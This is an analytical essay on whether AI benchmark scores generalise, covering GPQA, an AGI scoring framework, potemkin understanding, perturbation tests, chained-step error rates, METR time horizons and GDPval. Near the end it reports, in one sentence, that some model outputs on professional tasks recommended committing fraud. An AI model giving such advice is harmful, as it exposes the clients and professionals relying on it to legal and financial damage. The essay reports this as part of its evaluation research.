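GPQA is an example of a test whose label covers much more than its sample of questions. Rein and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who had or were studying for doctorates. Other experts in the same field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. The questions had to be too hard for non-experts because the set was meant for research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

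Companies soon used GPQA for a different purpose. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it listed their results on 198 of its questions under the heading "graduate level reasoning".

GPQA's 448 questions are a reasonable number for measuring performance on questions of this kind. If they were a random sample, a score of 90% would have a margin of error of about 3 points. But graduate work also includes law, history, economics and mathematics. Even in chemistry, graduate students spend much of their time planning experiments and working out why earlier ones failed, which four-option questions don't test. The selection process also favoured questions that outsiders got wrong, so GPQA doesn't represent even ordinary exam questions in its three sciences. Some of its questions have since appeared in training data.

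Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish two inferences from results on ImageNet, the photograph-labelling contest. One is to other image-labelling problems and the other is to image classification as a whole, and each needs its own evidence. For GPQA, the first inference would be to other science questions and the second to graduate-level reasoning. A company could support the first by reporting results on newly written science questions. To support the second, it would need to test other subjects and other kinds of work.

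### Ten abilities as a definition of general intelligence

Testing a claim of general competence requires a much wider sample, and somebody has to decide what it should contain. Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues proposed an answer in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult in thinking tasks. To make this measurable, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of human test results. The theory arranges human abilities in a hierarchy, with narrow skills at the bottom, broad abilities above them and a general factor at the top.

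They chose ten areas, worth ten points each, and scored two of OpenAI's models:

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
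| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores are now out of date, but they show how uneven a model's abilities can be. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories, so it could not keep learning from experience as a new employee does. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead because a system could score 90 and still have a kind of amnesia.

The total, and so how close a system appears to be to general intelligence, also depends on the weights as well as the system's abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the areas equally to reward breadth, but the theory does not require this. If the first four areas counted for 20 points each and the other six shared the remaining 20, GPT-5 would have scored 79% instead of 57%.

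A more basic objection is that the list describes human abilities. These are correlated in people, so psychologists can learn a good deal from a few short tests, but the abilities of AI models may group differently. Ilić and Gignac began their study with abilities from the same theory and, as Kearns reports, could not get an acceptable fit when they assigned leaderboard tests to those abilities. Kearns thinks researchers can't carry whole systems over from human psychology without distorting them. Zhou and colleagues started from similar sources but left out working memory and processing speed, which they considered uninformative about AI. *A Definition of AGI* gives those two abilities a fifth of the total.

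Freiesleben defends starting from the human theory because it is the best tested one available, and because people who hear that a model can reason will assume it has the abilities that go with reasoning in a person. He accepts that a network for AI may turn out to be different, and cites *A Definition of AGI* among studies that suggest a mismatch, with models scoring very high on reasoning and very low on working memory.

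Even a complete set of high scores would not measure most of what people mean by competence at work. A well-educated adult could score 100 and still be unable to prepare a company's tax return. Hendrycks and colleagues intended to define human-level thinking, not to identify which jobs AI can do.

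## Experiments that change the form of the question

Correlations across thousands of models can't show whether one particular system has the ability its score suggests, but an experiment on that system gives more direct evidence. The tester takes something the system does well, asks for the same knowledge in a different way, and checks whether it still scores well. For example, an AI tax adviser that can state the rule for depreciating a van should also be able to spot a return that breaks it. If it can't, its good score depended partly on how the tester asked the question.

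The comparison is fair only if both versions require the same ability and are about equally hard. Ananya describes two experiments on older models that differ in this respect in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*. In one, researchers asked six models whether one sentence implied another, then reworded the second sentence without changing its meaning. On sentences outside their training data, the models changed as many as 58% of their decisions. In the other, GPT-4 had to add 27 and 62 in base 9, where the answer is 100 instead of 89. It did far better in base 10, but most people would too, so the drop doesn't show that GPT-4 failed to understand addition.

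### Keystones and potemkins

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) give a theory of why changing the form of a question should matter more for AI systems than for people. They argue that a short exam works for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

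They describe an interpretation of a concept as a function f that gives 1 for everything that counts as a valid use of the concept and 0 for everything else. The correct interpretation is f\*, and Fₕ is the set of all interpretations that a person might hold. A keystone is a smallest possible set S of questions for which

if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

In other words, only a person who understands the concept can answer every question in the keystone correctly.

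Suppose people misunderstand haiku in only two ways, by expecting lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables or by accepting any three-line poem. A tester then only needs to ask whether a 5-8-5 poem is a haiku. People with either misunderstanding say yes, so anyone who says no must understand the concept. But an AI system might accept any three-line poem of up to 17 syllables. It would correctly reject the 5-8-5 poem, which has 18, but wrongly accept a poem with lines of 6, 6 and 5. When a system passes such a test without understanding the concept, Mancoridis and colleagues call it potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend. They call each question that the system gets wrong in this way a potemkin.

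A keystone designed for people is a valid test of AI systems if the systems misunderstand a concept only in the ways people do. Without that assumption, a good exam score still predicts the score on similar questions, but it may not predict how well the system can use the concept.

### Defining a concept and using it

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues treated a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. For each concept that a model had defined correctly, the researchers then gave it three kinds of task:

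| Task | Example | Published potemkin rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say whether two words are a slant rhyme | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate | Write an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and the word "gravity" | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Fill in the missing part of a haiku | 0.40 | 40% |

The published rate for classifying is twice the actual error rate. A model that guesses between yes and no is wrong half the time, and the researchers doubled the figure so that guessing would score 1. According to the appendix, the researchers doubled only the classification figures, so halving the other two rates would be a mistake. The results for generating examples are consistent with this. Each model generated one example for each of the nine game theory concepts, and GPT-4o's rate was 0.78, or seven failures out of nine. Halving that rate would give three and a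 half failures, which is impossible.

Error rates of 28% to 40% after a correct definition are high, but these are averages, and the results vary widely by domain and task. Gemini 2.0 failed all nine game theory generation tasks but only two of the twelve literary ones. Claude 3.5 made no mistakes in generating or editing examples of psychological biases, but misclassified about 31% of the examples it was asked to classify. The editing average mostly reflects game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 edits.

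Some tasks also required more than knowing the definition. In one, models had to produce a three-by-three table of payoffs, all different, with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody can gain unless someone else loses. A student who understands Pareto optimality could easily get this wrong. For the biases, models had to judge whether a Reddit poster showed, say, naive cynicism, and the right answer was the majority view of three psychologists. People who understand the concept may disagree about such a post.

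There was no human comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the failure came from difficult tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that people who understood the concepts would not make the mistakes they report, such as offering a rhyme that plainly doesn't rhyme. That is convincing for those examples, but the researchers selected them for this purpose. They also didn't show that a definition is a keystone for people. Students memorise definitions they can't use, and Collins could explain gravitational-wave physics without being able to do the calculations.

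The researchers partly answered this last objection by requiring a model to define the concept and also classify several examples correctly. A model that did both was only modestly more likely to answer ten further questions correctly than one that had only defined the concept. But this is a demanding standard, since a model that is right 90% of the time would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

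Another of their experiments avoids most of these problems. A model wrote an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and then judged in a separate conversation which it was. Across nine models, the two answers conflicted about 11% of the time. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, in fewer than 2%. As with other consistency checks, a contradiction reveals an error however hard the task was, but agreement is weaker evidence that the model was right.

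A more general test uses the same reasoning. After a model correctly answered a question from the MMLU benchmark, it wrote five related questions, answered them, and graded both its answers and versions of them in which it had tried to insert a subtle error. Its grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time (0.62 after doubling). Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound, because a model that repeats its mistake when grading won't notice it. But some of the differences may arise because the model wrote an ambiguous question or failed to insert an error, which isn't quite the same as misunderstanding the concept.

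### Changing the names and numbers

An earlier and better-known experiment kept the kind of task the same and changed only the details. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, took 100 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times, which gave 5,000 new problems that needed the same steps as the originals. In another version, they added a clause to the problems that sounded relevant but wasn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

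These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Twenty-two of the 25 models did worse with new names and numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models were imitating solutions from their training data and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning. They also pointed to the variation in scores between the 50 sets of problems. Gemma2-9B's best score was more than 12 points above its worst.

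Chance alone would produce that much variation. If a model has a 79% chance of solving each problem, its scores on sets of 100 problems have a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores would typically be about 18 points apart. The fall in the average is harder to dismiss, but all 25 models took the same 100 original problems. If those happened to be slightly easier than the new ones, nearly every model would have scored lower on the new ones.

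The new problems do seem to have been a little harder. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the new problems contained larger numbers than the originals. They retested 20 of the models with a method that allows for some templates being harder than others, and found a statistically significant change in only eight. Four of those changes were no longer significant after they allowed for the size of the numbers. One small model, phi-2, no longer did worse on the new problems when it could write a program to do the arithmetic, so it had probably understood the problems but miscalculated. Only two models seemed to rely purely on learned patterns.

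A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, because 100 original problems are too few to reveal small differences. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under assumptions that other researchers have proposed. The fair conclusion is that changing the names and numbers in the problems made little difference to the best models of 2024 and some difference to several small ones.

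The irrelevant clause had a much larger effect, too large to be explained by sample size. Some pupils would probably subtract the small kiwis too, because they learn that every number in a school problem is there for a reason, but Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't test any pupils. Even if pupils do make this mistake, an AI tax adviser that deducted every figure a client mentioned would be a bad one.

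### Medical questions without the familiar answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed the answer options, not the question. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a medical benchmark, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked the questions, leaving 68 for which this was now the right choice. They argued that the change should lower a model's score if it had been recognising familiar answers, but not if it had been reasoning its way to them.

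All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama 3.3 from 55 to 29. The other three each got 18 to 25 fewer right, though the article's text and table differ on which model lost how many. The limits of the published confidence intervals are all multiples of 1/74, so the intervals seem to be based on 74 questions rather than the final 68.

The argument depends on the change not making a question harder for someone who reasons, but for people it does. *Multiple-choice test items with "none of the above" as an alternative* reports that virtually all published studies agree on this. To choose "none of the above" safely, a candidate has to reject every other option. If she has an independent 90% chance of rejecting each of three wrong answers, she rejects all three only 73% of the time. In the ordinary version, she could recognise the right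 answer without considering the others.

*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu et al., 2025) cites a study in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was the correct answer. The students lost about a third of their correct answers. Tam and colleagues made the same change to MMLU questions and report that 28 models lost 30% to 50% of theirs. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the better models reacted much as students do. The models lost least in mathematics, where they could work out the answer before looking at the options.

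*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) suggests another explanation for the drop. A model that ranks the options and picks the best one will often fail to choose "none of the above", even if it rates the others as poor. This would be a fault in a doctor, who sometimes has to notice that none of the obvious diagnoses fits, but it is different from lacking medical knowledge.

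Training can change the habit. Tam and colleagues trained a small Llama model on questions of this type, and its score rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none of the above" was correct but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was a wrong option. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from the model choosing "none of the above" more often, and a tester who used only questions where that was the correct answer would have overestimated the improvement.

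### Languages that nobody speaks

All of these experiments start from a good score and look for a form of the question that lowers it. In contrast, *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, September 2026) described invented languages to models, without any examples of the expected output, and looked for signs that the models could follow the rules. It tested the strong claim that a language model only reproduces superficial patterns, such as which words tend to occur together. On that view, a model should fail when the rules require text unlike anything it has seen.

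The experiments used GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen with and without its reasoning mode, and collected 50 outputs per rule from each of these five set-ups. In one test, the instructions listed letter pairs that are rare in English. When GPT-4o was asked for an ordinary English story, the listed pairs typically made up 0.2% of the pairs in its story. When the instructions described the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it, the figure was 57%. GPT-4o was therefore not just echoing letters from the instructions. Llama, a base model not trained to follow instructions, showed no reliable difference between the two conditions.

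The hardest tests were translations with an answer key. The first combined about 15 rules for tense, possession, family relationships and word order, and every model came closer to the right answer than random strings did. The second had about 17 rules and used mainly digits and punctuation, so the correct answer shared no characters with the instructions. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, Qwen in reasoning mode typically scored 0.65, GPT-4o 0.06, and OLMo and Llama 0. The second test had slightly more rules, but Zimmerman and colleagues think the unfamiliar symbols were an important part of the difficulty.

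Qwen sometimes produced a perfect translation, which it is very unlikely to have copied. The researchers searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from their materials and found only one of them, in unrelated contexts. A few successes are enough to refute the claim that a model can only reproduce surface patterns, but a buyer also needs to know how often the model succeeds. GPT-4o could follow complicated new rules in one set of symbols but almost completely failed to do so in another.

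### Newer models

Some models from 2026 handle changes of form much better than those of 2024, but others still lose a lot of accuracy. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tests models on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school pupils, rewritten in 13 ways. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, about as much as two much smaller open models. All the models coped fairly well with changes of wording, but some changes to the text's layout did far more damage. On one of these, Gemini scored 99% and the open model Qwen3 scored 16%. Since Claude could solve the original problems, it may have had more trouble reading the altered text than doing the mathematics.

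*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested models on 684 short programs, using the original inputs and ten altered inputs per program. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 99% on the original inputs and nearly 20 points lower on the altered ones. Gemini 3 Pro and three other models did slightly better on the altered inputs than on the originals, so the altered inputs can't have been much harder in general. One possible cause of GPT-5.2's drop is contamination. A small drop doesn't show competence by itself, however. Qwen2.5 Math 7B lost less than 2 points, but it had answered only 35% of the original questions correctly.

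A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret when the new form of the question requires an additional skill. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that Grok-4 was right 85% of the time when it wrote logical proofs and 69% of the time when it filled gaps in existing ones. Filling a gap also requires working out what the proof's author was doing, which may account for the difference.

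None of these tests reuses the questions from the earlier ones, so they don't give a rate of improvement. They do show that the latest models differ in how far they can be trusted. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) describes a design that would make such comparisons easier. It applies seven kinds of change, at five levels of strength, to the 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, so a tester can see how large a change a model tolerates.

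### How much a drop matters in use

When two versions of a question require the same ability and are equally hard, a drop in score from one to the other means that the score depended on the form. A buyer also needs to know how often her clients' questions will come in the form that lowers the score. If a share s of them do, and accuracy on those is lower by d, the system's average accuracy in use falls by s × d. These experiments measure d but not s.

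Suppose the tax adviser scores 20 points lower when a question arrives as a rambling email instead of a tidy exam question. If 2% of clients write such emails, its average falls by 0.4 points, which the buyer wouldn't notice, but if half of them do, it falls by 10 points. If the additional errors are serious failures, even the 2% case matters, because those errors make up 0.4% of all answers, about eight times the 0.05% limit for giving 100 answers safely.

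The largest drops in score don't necessarily matter most. Clients don't ask a tax adviser multiple-choice questions with "none of the above" as the last of four options, so a weakness with that format may do little harm. But nearly every client's email includes irrelevant details, and in 2024 such details lowered even o1-preview's score by about 15 points. Researchers choose changes they expect to reveal a weakness, not those most common at work. To estimate s, the tester has to collect questions from real clients and see how they ask them.

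## Experiments on tasks made of dependent steps

To prepare a tax return correctly, an AI system must get many steps right, and most of those steps use the results of earlier ones. A client may know how well the system does each step by itself, but a system that gets half of its returns right could have the same step scores as one that gets nearly all of them right.

### How a whole can differ from its parts

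Suppose a return takes ten steps, any mistake spoils it, and the system gets each step right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, 0.95¹⁰ or 60% of the returns are right. If the errors always fall together, because the system gets everything wrong for one client in 20 and nothing wrong for the others, 95% are right. If no two errors ever fall in the same return, only 50% are. The system may also notice and repair mistakes. The last column supposes that it finds and fixes all the errors in half of its faulty returns:

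| How the errors fall | Correct returns without repair | Correct returns with repair |
|---|---|---|
| Never two in one return | 50% | 75% |
| Independently | 60% | 80% |
| Always together | 95% | 97.5% |

In all of these cases, a tester who tries each step on different clients will measure 95% accuracy on each of the ten steps. She could tell the cases apart by testing all ten steps on the same clients and counting the clients for whom every step is right. To measure repair, she needs the system to prepare complete returns, because it can't notice that two totals disagree until it has worked out both.

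Sub-tasks may not be separable because errors can compound and because one step's output can change the next step. For example, a mistake about the country of residence makes every later figure wrong. A tester who supplies the correct country with each question will miss this effect.

Choosing the sub-tasks can also be part of the skill. If the system asks about foreign accounts for only 70% of the clients who have one, it will get the other 30% wrong even if it can answer every question about foreign accounts correctly. Finally, the parts may have to be consistent with one another. Two divorced parents' returns can each look correct but conflict because both claim the same child.

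### Two facts at a time

In 2022 Press and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic topics that required combining two facts. The models consistently failed to combine the facts even when they got both facts right, which the researchers called the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) confirmed the finding on newer models and a wider range of tasks. It defines the gap as the share of examples for which a model gets both steps right but the combination wrong.

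One of its tasks is to identify a book's author and then the author's year of birth. Suppose a model gets both steps right for 80 out of 100 books when asked about each step separately, but gives the right year for only 50 of those 80 when it sees just the title. The gap is then 30%. A tester who had asked only about the separate steps would have expected 80 correct answers.

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri and colleagues, 2023) studied longer chains, such as multi-digit multiplication, and argued that accuracy falls quickly as the number of steps grows. Both lines of research began with models that did little or no reasoning before answering, and later experiments show that such reasoning makes a substantial difference.

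### Adding numbers for a long time

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that requires a model only to carry out steps, without planning or knowing any facts. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. In each turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

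Seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families took the test without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

If a model has a constant chance p of getting each step right and never recovers from a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

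H = ln(s) / ln(p).

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% it has an even chance of completing 693, so an improvement that hardly shows in a test of single steps lets the model complete a task ten times longer. If accuracy were constant, failing by turn 15 more often than not would correspond to about 95% per step, well below the models' near-perfect accuracy on first steps. Accuracy must therefore have fallen during the task, as the researchers found when they scored each turn.

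To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the model's earlier answers. With a fully correct record, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so a long conversation does some harm by itself. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the researchers put more wrong answers into the record. The largest models tested, with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect after a correct record but also did worse after a faulty one. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. A tester who sets each step in a fresh conversation would miss it, because the model would not see its earlier answers.

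Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer showed no such effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more steps at once. The researchers measured the largest number of words in a single message that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 managed at most six without reasoning, while its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

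If the errors were independent, those last figures would imply per-step accuracies of 99.81% for Gemini and 99.99% for GPT-5. On a test of 200 single steps, Gemini would then get full marks about 69% of the time and GPT-5 about 98% of the time. The test would usually fail to separate the two models, even though GPT-5 can do a task 18 times as long. Sinha and colleagues caution that success on this task is necessary for long real-world work but not sufficient. They supplied the plan, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model would choose the right steps.

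### The same steps inside a longer task

A model may also do a step worse simply because the step belongs to a longer task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested this with chains of arithmetic in which each value comes from the one before:

xₖ = aₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ.

The model was given the starting value and the lists of a's and b's, and had to write out every x. Each 24-step problem was the first half of a 48-step problem, so the first 24 answers were the same in both. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B did 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, but in only 573 when the problem went on to step 48. Two more sets of problems gave gaps of 9.5 to 14 percentage points. With gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the gap was 31.5 points for the first 48 steps of a 96-step problem.

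Most of Qwen's drop came from the longer lists in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens (pieces of text). The lists explained about half of gpt-oss-20b's drop. The second half of a problem was also much harder than the first. If both halves of a 48-step problem had been equally hard, Qwen's success rate on the whole problem would have been the square of its rate on the first half. The actual rate was about 50 percentage points lower. But when Zhao set the second half as a new problem, starting from the correct value at step 24, the error rate fell back to about what it was on short problems.

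A tester who set the two halves separately would have credited Qwen with an ability it lost when it had to do both together. This is strong evidence for these two models on this artificial task. Its relevance to tax returns depends on whether longer returns also come with more papers to search through, which seems likely.

### METR's time horizon

Most real projects don't have numbered steps. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Contractors with about five years' experience on average attempt most of the tasks, and the average of their successful times gives each task's length. AI models then try the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates success to human time t:

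S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

The number h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model takes. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the result doesn't measure the model's horizon in other fields, such as tax work.

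METR only accepts tasks that can't easily be split into independent pieces. It counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. The time horizon therefore measures success on whole tasks whose parts probably can't be separated.

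### A half-life for AI systems

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. The hazard is the chance of failing in the next minute of the task, given no failure so far. If it is constant, success declines like a radioactive substance:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

A model with a 50% chance of completing a day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps, that failing any one of them fails the task, and that AI systems are not good at recovering from mistakes.

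The model also predicts that the 80% horizon will be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. Ord compared this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a set of short posts on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's figures for two later models:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
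| o3 | 92 min | 20 min | 30 min |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 25 min | 44 min |

The prediction is too high for all three models, and by more for the newer ones. The models took largely the same tasks, so the results are not independent. Still, a buyer who used the half-life to decide which jobs GPT-5 could do with 80% reliability would have chosen jobs that were too long. The two curves differ more at higher reliability. For 99% success, Ord's curve gives GPT-5 a horizon of about two minutes and METR's gives about 30 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks.

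Zhao recounts that Ord changed his mind in 2026 and concluded that the hazard probably falls as a task goes on. But the table could look like this even if the hazard stayed constant within every task. Suppose a model has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and eight hours on the other half. The combined curve has a 50% horizon of 91 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes, almost exactly o3's figures. The hazard seems to fall because the model fails most of the hard tasks early, leaving the easy ones. Ord's 2025 paper mentions this possibility in a footnote. Zhao proves that any curve of METR's type could come from a mix of tasks that each have a constant hazard, if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon.

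METR's repeated runs show that tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had an even chance of success, six runs of a task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changed as tasks lengthened from 2 to 30 minutes, then rose steadily. If the hazard were constant, a model that succeeds on 95% of 2-minute tasks would succeed on only 46% of 30-minute tasks.

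Repeated runs also allow a more direct test. If the hazard is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same risk as one run of an equally difficult two-hour task, so the share of one-hour tasks that a model completes in both of two runs should equal its success rate at two hours. If the hazard rises during a task, the two short runs carry less risk than the long one, and the share will match the success rate at some task length under two hours. Zhao's median estimate of that length, for ten strong models in METR's newer data, is about 86 minutes, which suggests a rising hazard.

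That result is fragile, because the 95% interval excluded a constant hazard for nine of the ten models, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The test also assumes that the early part of a long task is no harder than a short task, which was false in the arithmetic experiment. Nobody yet knows how the hazard changes within a real task, and a half-life is best treated as a rough rule for estimating success rates.

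### The latest horizons

Horizons have grown so fast that METR has repeatedly run short of long tasks. In January, METR (2026) reported that its suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and that it had measured human times for only five. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026), put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

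For its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon, the length of task models can complete, doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In its discussion of modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that the limited choice of tasks often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in both directions, so an estimate of 40 hours would have a range of 20 to 80 hours.

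The human times add further uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount does not change their growth rate, so the rate of progress is better established than any one model's horizon.

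The November update also included tasks that require the model to choose what to do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, and the first result depends on the staff's opinion. But they suggest that models with a week-long horizon on well-specified work don't have the same horizon on work where they must decide what is worth doing.

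### When the parts are enough

For some work, a buyer needs only the scores on the parts. If the tax adviser answers 1,000 unrelated client questions with 95% accuracy, 950 answers will be correct on average, whether the errors are independent or correlated. Correlation between errors affects the average only when one bad part spoils the others.

Removing the links between steps can also make them more nearly separable. In one arm of Zhao's experiment, each sum was written out in full, so no answer depended on an earlier one. Qwen then got all of the first 24 sums right 99.9% of the time in short problems. That rate fell by 3.6 points in long problems, compared with 9.5 points when the sums were chained. Sinha and colleagues found that deleting the earlier conversation reduced self-conditioning in models that didn't reason. A tax firm could use both results by having an accountant approve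 the client's residence and income before the system starts the next stage in a new conversation. The system's scores on the separate stages would then be a better guide to the finished return, though the firm would also have to pay the accountant.

A system can also do better on a whole task than its step scores suggest. If it makes mistakes when adding figures itself, it can write a short program to add them. It can also check its work. Suppose it gets 60% of returns right, and a reliable check detects the wrong ones so that it can start again. If the attempts are independent, a second attempt raises the success rate to 84% and a third to 94%. Ord suggests that something similar may explain why people's success rate fell more slowly on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded about 50% of the time at an hour and a half, which would imply 6% at 12 hours, but their success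 rate was still above 20%. He also notes that mixing people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

How much a system gains from trying again depends on why it failed. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, asking models to verify their answers didn't fully remove self-conditioning. GPT-5 never succeeded on a third of METR's two-hour tasks, so it would still have failed those with unlimited retries and a perfect check after each attempt.

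## Comparisons of test scores with work and use

A tax firm could check whether a system's exam score predicts how well it does client work by giving it some real client work and seeing how much of it the partners would sign. Researchers have made such comparisons for office work, freelance projects, software repairs and medical advice. These comparisons give direct evidence about whether results on test tasks extrapolate to real work.

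### Office tasks and freelance projects

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals with 14 years' experience on average to turn their own work into tasks for AI models. The OpenAI benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and a typical one takes an expert about seven hours. Each task includes a request, usually with reference files, and the document, spreadsheet or other product the professional made. For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared the model's product with the professional's without being told which was which. The blinding was imperfect because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes identified itself by name.

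Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at launch, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. When other experts re-rated the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they preferred the model's work in about 23% of ratings and found it acceptable but weaker in nearly half. They found it unfit for use in about 29%, including the 3% of all ratings in which they judged it catastrophic, for reasons such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. GPT-5 lost about 60% of its comparisons, so by this standard nearly 2% of all its work was catastrophic. That is more than 30 times the 0.05% limit for giving 100 answers safely.

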